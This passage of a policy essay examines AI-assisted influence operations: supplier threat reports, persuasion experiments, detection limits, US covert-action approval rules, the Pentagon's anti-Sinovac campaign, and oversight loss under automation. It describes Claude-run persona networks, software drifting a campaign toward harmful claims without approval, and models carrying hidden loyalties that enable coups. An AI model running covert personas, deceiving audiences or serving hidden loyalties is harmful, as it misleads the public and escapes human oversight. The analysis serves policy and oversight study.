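Evidence of actual use comes mostly from the companies that supply the models, because they can see what their users type. OpenAI has published reports on influence operations since 2024. In June 2025 it said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China (Michigan Public, *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, 2025).

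OpenAI's fullest account of a state operation concerns a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 he asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later he asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports he uploaded described "cyber special operations" involving hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI found matching posts online, but almost no one had viewed them.

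A later case comes closer to automating distribution. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts likely based in China used ChatGPT to write comments as fictional Americans and Chinese immigrants. They also used it to write code for logging in to several platforms and managing interactions there, and to polish their work reports.

In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that much of what it published was their own research. The operators also said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a divisive Ukrainian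 nationalist. A member of the European Parliament responded to one event, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Russian operators behind a fake think-tank used ChatGPT mostly to tell their superiors how well they were doing. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they also asked it to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims. AI may make an operation look more successful to the people who pay for it, and anyone who relies on the operators' internal reports has to allow for this.

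AI also had a supporting role in another Russian case. Fortune (2026) investigated the "International Burke Institute", whose website listed scholars who had died before the institute existed and one who learned from the reporter that it was using her name. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI said its models had produced posts to promote the site's content but had not written the content itself, which included copied academic work.

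Other Russian propagandists may be trying to influence chatbots. A group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network republishes millions of articles a year, though few people visit the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found false claims in only about 5 per cent of answers, mostly on topics with little reliable coverage. The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. Neither test shows that the network's owners set out to influence chatbots, though that aim would explain why they publish so much for so few readers.

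Many of these cases involve private contractors, so it is hard to tell who is in charge. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and pitch them to real outlets, about a dozen of which ran nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI thought a commercial firm had probably been hired to do the work but could not identify it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) links another campaign to what looked like a Russian marketing company, which also used other firms' AI tools to make videos.

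The best documented Israeli contractor is STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. In May 2024, OpenAI said STOIC had used OpenAI's models to write comments about the war in Gaza for fake accounts. The New York Times reported the following month that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign for about $2 million. The ministry denied this.

Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that influence operators used its model Gemini for research, translation and inventing personas, and that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of this use. That figure covers only Gemini's users, and the Chinese case shows why it can't be applied to all influence operators. Operators who run a model on their own computers never appear in a supplier's records. Suppliers may therefore be catching only the less careful operators, or only the parts of an operation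 where operators prefer an American model.

### How close an operation has come to running itself

In the most automated case on record, which Anthropic reported in April 2025, a commercial service used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The service used Claude to write comments and to choose whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore other users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled state-backed ones but had not confirmed that any government was involved.

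People set up this system, accepted the clients and chose each persona's politics. Claude then made decisions that a person with a list of talking points used to make, such as whether to answer a stranger's complaint about fuel prices. In a Chinese commentator system of the kind Ohlberg describes, a person still has to post the comment and could decide not to if it seemed cruel or stupid. With the Claude system, a client could approve a persona's politics without seeing any of its replies.

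### Detecting fake accounts and synthetic media

A platform can look for false accounts by how they behave, for example by finding groups that post the same links within seconds of each other. Comparing 10,000 accounts that discuss the port with one another would involve about 50 million pairs. If the software wrongly links unrelated accounts only once in every million comparisons, it will still link about 50 innocent pairs. It will also find farmers who really are coordinating, but who have every right in a democracy to all post a letter written by their union.

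The posts themselves are even less reliable evidence. In OpenAI's own tests, a detector it released in 2023 caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the tool within six months. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested free deepfake detectors on fakes that people had shared online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test collections. Detectors and fakes have both changed since, so a detector's score on an old collection is a poor guide to how it will do on a new video.

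Goldstein now works on telling AI personas from people. This would help against a network like the one using Claude, but it would not have exposed the research centre in Latin America, where people wrote much of the material in good faith. It might also flag an honest immigrant who uses an LLM to correct her English. An agency looking for disinformation needs to know who is behind a message and whether they are lying about it, and whether AI wrote the message is only weak evidence of either.

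AI suppliers can often detect disinformation better because they see the prompts. The Russian operators exposed themselves by asking ChatGPT to write up their deceptions, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that using AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". But this method depends on a company reading its customers' conversations. Social media platforms used to do more of the searching, and Lawfare reports that detection has become harder since they cut the teams responsible for it.

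Detection still forces operators to do more work. To avoid it, GoLaxy had to stop posting in bulk and make each persona behave like one person, with a single device and regular hours. Ohlberg notes that this makes coordination harder to spot but takes more effort for each account.

Agencies can easily use the same software to monitor lawful speech. To find a foreign persona posing as an American farmer, an analyst has to read conversations among American farmers. A program that groups accounts by the arguments they repeat will group real supporters of a cause with any fake ones. If the agency keeps the results, it has a list of people who hold a political view, which would also be useful to a propagandist.

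### The closed American offices

This overlap was part of the case against the US offices that tracked foreign influence, most of which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had combined the agencies' findings.

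The administration's main reason was that it saw this work as censorship. Officials had told social media companies about false posts on subjects such as the 2020 election and Covid-19 vaccines, and the companies had removed some of them. Rubio said his department's office had helped to silence Americans. In 2024, the Supreme Court had dismissed a lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their injuries, so it never decided whether the contacts were lawful.

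Six months after Bondi disbanded the task force, Goldstein and Benson argued in The Salt Lake Tribune that the FBI should help platforms identify and counter false personas, and warned that without better defences the country would be "completely exposed". Both sides have a point. The offices' work included asking platforms to remove Americans' posts, which puts pressure on lawful speech, but also telling the public when a Russian agency runs a website, which does not. The government could have banned the requests and kept the warnings.

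Even with a ban on requests, the government would still have had to decide how much the analysts could read. Under President Biden, intelligence officials tracked foreign operations before the 2024 election but never assessed whether the operations worked, because they said this would have meant going through Americans' social media posts and compromising their right to free speech. This limit protected privacy, but the government warned the public about campaigns without knowing how much they mattered.

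Private companies now issue more of the public warnings about disinformation, and they choose what to disclose. OpenAI's October 2026 report did not give the number of accounts involved or name the people ultimately behind them. In June the company published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), about accounts that had, among other things, spread images critical of data centres. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how Americans see people who oppose them. Its findings may be accurate, but the government has closed most of the offices that could have checked them.

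## Do AI influence operations work, and who must approve them?

US officials warned voters about foreign influence operations in 2024 without assessing whether any of them worked. That would have required measuring how much each operation published, how many people saw it, and whether it changed what those people believed or did. AI has clearly increased how much propagandists can publish, and in experiments it changes people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. There is much less evidence that a real AI operation has changed many minds, partly because the operations outsiders have measured mostly reached few people.

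The United States runs secret influence operations too, and its laws require a senior official to approve each campaign but don't require anyone to approve each message. That mattered less when people wrote the messages, because at least one person had read each one.

### More articles, equally convincing

DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 articles posted on the site between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories from a few outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the outlet's name. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the switch because some articles still contained notes from the model, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

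After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered more subjects, since the model could take an ordinary Fox News report and add the slant the site's operators wanted. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to use. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site around the same time.

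The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the site switched to AI. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish far more without making the articles noticeably worse.

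The survey didn't measure how many people read the site. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The researchers think the routine articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, doubling the number of articles would not have doubled the site's influence.

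### How many people saw it

Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people working on its campaign around the 2016 US election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, they published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. An LLM could write a week's worth of those items in an afternoon. The reach estimate may include people who scrolled past without reading.

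The agency's Twitter content also reached users very unevenly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If a million users saw posts ten million times in total, 10,000 of them would account for seven million views, or 700 each, while the rest would average about three.

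Many of the AI operations that companies have exposed did no better. Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI traced to the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and none of the posts by the 100 personas that Claude ran went viral. These cases may be unrepresentative, though, because companies would not have exposed an operation that persuaded people without attracting attention.

### Fourteen minutes with an AI

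Persuasion experiments avoid the problem of reach by paying people to take part. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

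Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to one of the models, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial change.

The researchers also tested what made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average, which weakens the case for buying detailed psychological profiles, although a profile could still help an operator decide whom to contact. Training mattered more than personalisation. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, a small open model's effect rose from about six points to nine, about the same as a much larger commercial model's. A government with modest resources could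 therefore build a persuasive system without a supplier's permission.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average set-up produced about one false claim per conversation. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. They look more like a side effect of making so many claims.

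*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

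| Human persuader | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

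A covert account that instantly answers with 300 words doesn't look like someone typing on a phone, and participants found the slower AI more human. An operator who wants his personas to pass as people would probably have to give up much of the advantage the experiments measured. He would still have a system about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and he could run thousands of copies of it.

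In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they believe, at least when very little money is at stake.

The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months after the conversations.

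### Why a paid participant isn't a passing reader

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger and typically did so for 14 minutes. Someone scrolling on a phone might look at the same argument for two seconds, and may also see a friend mocking it in the next post. Unlike the participants, that person can leave at any time without losing anything.

A rough way to apply the results to a real audience is

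$$\text{average change}=\text{share who engage}\times\text{change in those who do}$$

Suppose a million people see a persona's posts and one in a thousand has a proper conversation with it. If each of those 1,000 people shifts by 12.9 points, the average shift across the whole audience is about 0.013 points. If the effect fades as it did in the experiment, only about 0.002 points remain several months later. A post that shifted every reader by just 0.05 points would have a larger immediate effect. Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of experiments, has argued elsewhere that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in mass digital persuasion.

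But some influence operations need only a small audience. If an agency wants 200 officers in a foreign garrison to doubt their commander, it can talk to each of them for weeks, and a tiny average effect across a whole country would be irrelevant. A short-lived effect can also be enough when the target has one decision to make, such as whether to attend a protest tomorrow. The experiments therefore raise more concern about small operations like these than about national elections, although nobody has tested whether a foreign officer would respond like a British volunteer.

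### Sceptics and swarms

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are probably exaggerated. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news, however much of it AI produces, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve. They think AI will do more to help groups that previously lacked the staff for monitoring and propaganda, and will also help governments that can build their preferred version of events into the models. Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed and is mostly a prediction, but it fits what outsiders know about past operations.

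In *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned of "swarms" of AI agents, which neither the past operations nor the experiments tested. Each agent would keep its own identity and memory. Together they would pursue a common goal on several platforms, varying their tone and adapting to people's replies with little human supervision.

A swarm could make people believe that most of their neighbours already hold an opinion. People often judge what is normal or true by what others seem to think, so 50 seemingly independent accounts might persuade someone when one eloquent stranger could not. That person would be making the same mistake as an analyst who counts one informant's story twice. Older campaigns posted identical text from many accounts, which platforms can easily detect, but an LLM can reword each copy. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines this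 threat and notes that repeating a claim tends to make people think it is true.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. Christopher Summerfield, one of Schroeder's co-authors, also worked on both of Hackenburg's studies. But those studies measured conversations with a single persuader, so they can't show whether a false majority works.

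The next time a platform finds a large network of AI personas, it could help settle the disagreement, because it has records of who saw the posts and who replied. Researchers could compare people whose feeds happened to show the posts with similar people whose feeds did not, and ask both groups what they believe and what they think their neighbours believe. They would also need to repeat the questions several months later and, where possible, check what people did. The sceptics would be right if contact with the personas was concentrated among a few people who mostly agreed with them already. If the personas reached many ordinary users, and those users came to overestimate support for a view and then adopted it, the warning would look justified.

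The study would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, by the usual standard of statistical significance, is roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* measures how widely opinions vary and *δ* is the size of the effect. If *σ* is 25 points and the effect is half a point, each group needs about 39,000 people. A smaller study that found nothing would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

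For now, the sceptics have better evidence about large audiences. Their case is weaker when a swarm targets one town or profession, because a few hundred false accounts could outnumber the real people discussing a subject there.

### Who has to sign

In American law, a covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding" that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The president can't use a finding to approve an action that has already happened.

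Normally the president must report the finding to the intelligence committees in Congress before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit this report to a small group of congressional leaders. He must also tell Congress about any significant change to the operation.

The definition leaves out traditional military activities. In December 2019 Congress put secret military information operations into that category. The provision, now in a note to the U.S. Code, covers operations meant to influence people in places where there is no fighting. Lawfare explained that Congress was following the approach it had already taken to military cyber operations. The Pentagon can therefore run false accounts abroad without a presidential finding if the defence secretary authorises the operation.

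Since December 2022, U.S. law has also required the Pentagon to notify Congress about plans for "military information support operations". The Pentagon has gone back to calling these psychological operations.

| | Covert action | Military information support operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves it | The president, in a written finding | The head of a major military command, who approves the plan |
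| When Congress hears | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours after it starts |
| Who hears | The intelligence committees | The defence committees |
| What requires a new notice | A significant change | A change in scope |

The military's notice must describe the plan's aims, intended audience, methods, cost, expected duration and personnel. It doesn't have to include the number of messages, the software that writes them or the results of any tests. If four soldiers with an LLM carried out a plan instead of 40 soldiers, the notice would differ in the line about personnel, and perhaps in a sentence about methods.

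Both sets of rules protect Americans. No covert action may be "intended" to influence US politics, public opinion, policies or media, and a similar ban applies to secret military operations "designed" to do so. Because these bans depend on an operation's purpose, they don't rule out posts written for foreign audiences, which Americans can easily come across. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's adviser on information operations to manage that risk.

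An AI persona makes this harder because it replies. Suppose the US military runs a persona that poses as a farmer near the port and blames smugglers for high prices. The clerk's cousin in Ohio sees the post and argues with it. A soldier running the account could look at her profile, realise she is American and stop. Software might spend fifteen minutes changing her mind. Nobody designed the operation to influence her, so it might not break the ban, even though the ban exists to protect people like her.

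### Approving 20,000 messages a day

These laws have always let senior officials, such as a president who signs a finding, approve a campaign and leave the wording to others. The people who wrote the messages might notice that a sentence was false, cruel or likely to get somebody killed. If software writes the messages, the agency has to decide whether anyone will still read them before they go out.

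If the farmer persona and others like it sent 20,000 messages a day, reading them all at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours a day, the full-time work of about 21 officers. Two officers would have less than three seconds for each message, so their approval would be nominal.

They could read a random sample instead. If 1 per cent of the messages were unacceptable, the chance that 300 random messages would include none of them is

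$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

An officer who spends two and a half hours reading 300 sampled messages and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent are unacceptable. But 1 per cent of 20,000 messages a day is 200, and one of those might tell a parent not to take a child to hospital. Sampling works for checking tone or general accuracy. For rare and serious harms, the agency would have to block certain subjects altogether.

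The sample must also come from messages the system has sent. An officer can approve 50 example answers in advance, but the system writes each reply in response to what somebody has just told it.

The software may also change the campaign after it has been approved. Suppose an officer approves the message that smuggling raises prices. The system tries hundreds of versions, and people reply most to one claiming that smuggled fertiliser poisons wells, so it sends more of those. Within a week, the campaign is about poisoned wells, though no one decided to change it. The law requires notice of a change in scope, but this depends on someone detecting the change.

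The experiments suggest that this could easily happen. Choosing the most persuasive replies made open models slightly less accurate, and participants in the 2026 study were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. An operator who tracks only engagement would get no warning that this was happening. Approval would be more useful if it specified the facts the system may use, the subjects it must avoid, how many people it may contact and what would make it stop. The agency would need ordinary code, outside the LLM, to enforce those limits.

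### The campaign against Sinovac

People can approve a harmful campaign without AI. In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that the US military had tried to discredit Chinese vaccines and other medical aid in the Philippines in 2020. The military wanted to counter China's influence and retaliate for Chinese efforts to blame the United States for the pandemic. According to The News International's reprint of the investigation, it used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack the quality of face masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first Covid-19 vaccine available in the country.

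China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, cited the Reuters investigation in reporting that the Pentagon overruled strong objections to the operation from senior American diplomats in South-East Asia. President Trump's defence secretary approved the operation, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*. According to a commentary in the Mindanao Times, it continued for months under President Biden, even after social media executives had warned his administration, which later shut it down.

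The Pentagon stood by the campaign on the day Reuters published its report. Eleven days later, according to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), it admitted "missteps" in a document to the Philippine government. A former presidential spokesman described the document on a podcast. A former Philippine health secretary told Reuters she was sure many people who died of Covid-19 did not need to. That may be true, but working out how many deaths the campaign caused would require knowing who saw the posts and then refused a vaccine.

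The officials in this case had time, authority and information, including warnings from diplomats not to run the campaign. AI would probably not have changed their decision. Having people write the posts did not stop the campaign either. The Mindanao Times commentary notes that nobody resigned or leaked it at the time, so the case gives little reason to hope that staff will refuse to carry out a bad order.

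But AI could have made the campaign more harmful. The false accounts could have answered worried parents' questions at any hour, in several Philippine languages. Even persuasion that fades within months might have mattered, because someone who hears a frightening claim on the morning of her appointment may stay at home. The accounts would still have had the usual trouble finding an audience.

The diplomats might also have had less chance to object if software had chosen the messages. Reuters wrote that the military's propaganda "morphed" into an anti-vaccine campaign, so its subject could shift even with people in charge. If the approved plan had been only to reduce China's influence, software looking for the most effective message might have chosen to attack the vaccine without being told to, and the diplomats might have learned about it from the posts. Congress introduced the 48-hour notice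 after the campaign had ended, so the Pentagon would now have to tell the defence committees about such a plan, but it could do so up to two days after the first posts went out.

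## What do overseers lose when fewer people do the work?

As far as anyone has reported, nobody leaked the Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac while it was running, though any of the people writing its posts could have. Judges, inspectors and legislators depend on people like them, because overseers can rarely find an abuse inside a secret agency unless somebody there tells them where to look. As software takes over the work, fewer people know enough to tell them. Good logs could make up for part of the loss if somebody independent reads them, but since 2025 the United States has weakened several of the bodies that might do so.

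### Forty witnesses or four

A person who thinks an order is wrong can refuse it, raise objections with her superiors, report it to an inspector or leak it. Leaders who expect an order to leak may decide not to give it, so staff can restrain an agency even when they take none of these steps.

Suppose several people work on an unlawful campaign, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

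$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

With 40 people, that comes to about 55 per cent. If four people with an LLM do the same work, it falls to 8 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another and an agency can choose people who won't talk.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this argument to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone seizing power illegally has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because they refused. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of systems that obey one leader, hidden loyalties that someone trains into a model and testers miss, and a small group alone having access to the most capable models. It recommends that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with coups, and that they audit models for hidden loyalties.

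Their argument is a forecast about future systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as military planning. But a much smaller version of the problem could arise with current software. A director who wanted to read a political opponent's messages would once have needed an analyst to find them, a linguist to translate them and somebody to write them up. An AI agent could do all of this, and the director might be the only person who knew.

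### What refusal has achieved

In September 2014, 43 veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 told the prime minister and the army chief that they would no longer do reserve duty involving Palestinians in the occupied territories. They said the unit gathered details such as Palestinians' illnesses and sexual orientation, and that Israel used these to pressure people into becoming informers. The army questioned why they had gone to the press before their commanders. About 200 other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning them, and the army later dismissed the 43 from the reserves. There is no public sign that the unit collected less as a result. A decade later, the unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations.

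In 2003, a single lieutenant in the same unit had achieved more. According to *Rise and Kill First*, Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, the air force was waiting for him to report when there were people in a Fatah building in Gaza. He concluded that the aim was to kill whoever happened to be inside, and withheld the information until the chance to strike had passed. The unit removed him from his post. His refusal stopped the strike because the air force needed his report at that moment, whereas the army could replace the 43. +972 Magazine has since reported that Israel uses software to alert officers when a man marked as a target enters his home.

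More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, partly because it could not easily replace engineers with their skills. But the Pentagon found another supplier, and Maven was later used in the war with Iran.

Edward Snowden's leak changed the law. In 2013 he revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans, a programme that the surveillance court and the congressional intelligence committees already knew about. After the public found out, a federal appeals court held that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended it in 2015. But Snowden also took a vast number of documents about spying on foreign governments, much of it lawful, and the House intelligence committee later said that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.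 A leak is a crude form of oversight because one person decides what the public should know, and that person can be badly wrong.

Snowden had worked as a system administrator, which gave him unusually wide access. Two months after his first disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 per cent and automating their work. This was a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it also meant that far fewer people could see what the agency was doing.

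### When staff are the problem

Some people with access to secrets also abuse that access. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Chuck Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and auditors found the searches four days later. The FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data included some for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

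Software has no personal motive to look up a former girlfriend, and it can block any search that lacks a written justification, whether a recruit or the director requests it. A correction to a program also applies to every user at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a legal blog that favours renewing the programme, reports that the FBI's system now records each use of the filter tool behind the sealed ruling as several queries, and restricts it accordingly. It also reports that the FBI complies with its latest query rules 98.5 per cent of the time.

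Having many employees doesn't make an agency gentle either. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in 1989, and very few of them refused to do their jobs. A small agency whose every search a judge could inspect would clearly be better than the Stasi.

These examples make a strong case for logging, and an agency that keeps thorough logs may well commit fewer abuses than one that relies on its employees' consciences. But most of them involve employees breaking rules that their managers wanted to enforce. Abuse is harder to catch when managers ordered it, because they may also control the log. Logs alone are sometimes not enough to expose even ordinary misconduct. Another of the 12 NSA employees listened to foreign women's calls over about five years, and investigators learned of it only after a woman he was involved with suspected him and told someone.

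### What a log has to contain

In the automated version of the port story, four people signed something, but none of them could have told an inspector why the clerk's text became a warning about weapons. A useful log would have to record what the people replaced by automation would have known.

| What a witness could have told the inspector | What the system would have to record |
| --- | --- |
| The clerk's phrase had two meanings | The original text, every translation the model produced, and the model's version |
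| Both reports came from one informant | The documents the software used, their sources, and those just below the cut-off |
| Nobody had time to check the file | What the approver saw, what she opened, and for how long |
| Somebody lowered the threshold on Friday | Every change to a threshold or instruction, with a name and a reason |
| An officer objected and lost the argument | The objection and the answer to it |
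| The linguists never saw some texts that mattered | The discarded texts, or a random sample of them |

Keeping discarded texts intrudes on privacy, since most come from people of no interest to the agency. Keeping only a small random sample and deleting it early would be a sensible compromise.

The log must also be hard to alter. One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if somebody alters a comma. The system computes each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

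$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here *r* is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and *h* is the resulting code. If an official rewrites Tuesday's entry, every later code stops matching. The agency could send the last code of each day to a court, which would learn nothing about the contents but could later detect tampering. But hashing can't reveal anything the system never recorded. When the FBI's filter searches didn't count as queries, even a perfectly secure log of queries would have left them out.

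Somebody then has to read the log. That person needs to be able to search it without asking the agency for each record, understand how the software works, and question the people who run it. The agency's head must not be able to remove her from her job. If only managers can read the log, they can use it to find out who has been objecting, which gives staff another reason to keep quiet.

Random sampling is as poor at finding rare abuses as it is at finding rare dangerous messages. If one decision in 1,000 is unlawful, an inspector would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A linguist who was worried about a decision could tell the inspector which file to read.

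### American overseers since 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is well placed to read such logs because its members can see classified records. It normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams.

In April 2026, under rules the full board had adopted for periods without a quorum, the board's staff published a report praising Section 702. They warned that FBI agents might now search for Americans too rarely and could miss threats as a result. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nextgov that it was "a BethCLOB report", referring to Beth Williams, the board's only member. The board's spokesperson described it as the work of professional staff. The report's compliance figures may be accurate, but a board with one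 member can't publish opposing views from its members. The full board did so in 2023, when it split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for Americans, with Williams in the minority.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled that two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had been illegally dismissed (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, kept them out while the government appealed, reasoning that the public suffers when a court wrongly shields the president's appointees from his supervision. That argument has some democratic merit, since voters can hold a president responsible for officials he controls, but it is a poor fit for a board that Congress created to examine the president's own agencies. The court later paused the case to wait for a Supreme Court ruling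 on a similar dismissal (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). By November 2026 the case was before a panel again. The members argue that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

In January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and State departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. Intelligence employees have a protected route to Congress through inspectors general. In 2019 an employee used it to report Trump's call with Ukraine's president, drawing on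 accounts from more than half a dozen officials. The House impeached Trump over the matter, and in 2020 he dismissed the inspector general who had handled the complaint.

The Pentagon cut its weapons-testing staff at about the same time as it closed its programme to reduce civilian harm. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office that oversees realistic testing of weapons from 94 staff to 46, which the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The remaining staff have to evaluate weapons that increasingly depend on AI and should be retested whenever their software changes.

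The congressional committees and the surveillance court still work, and the court reportedly caught the FBI's unrecorded filter searches. If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the court may gain power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing authorisation expires. But in June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap, and surveillance under such an order might have no court supervision.

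### The 2024 framework

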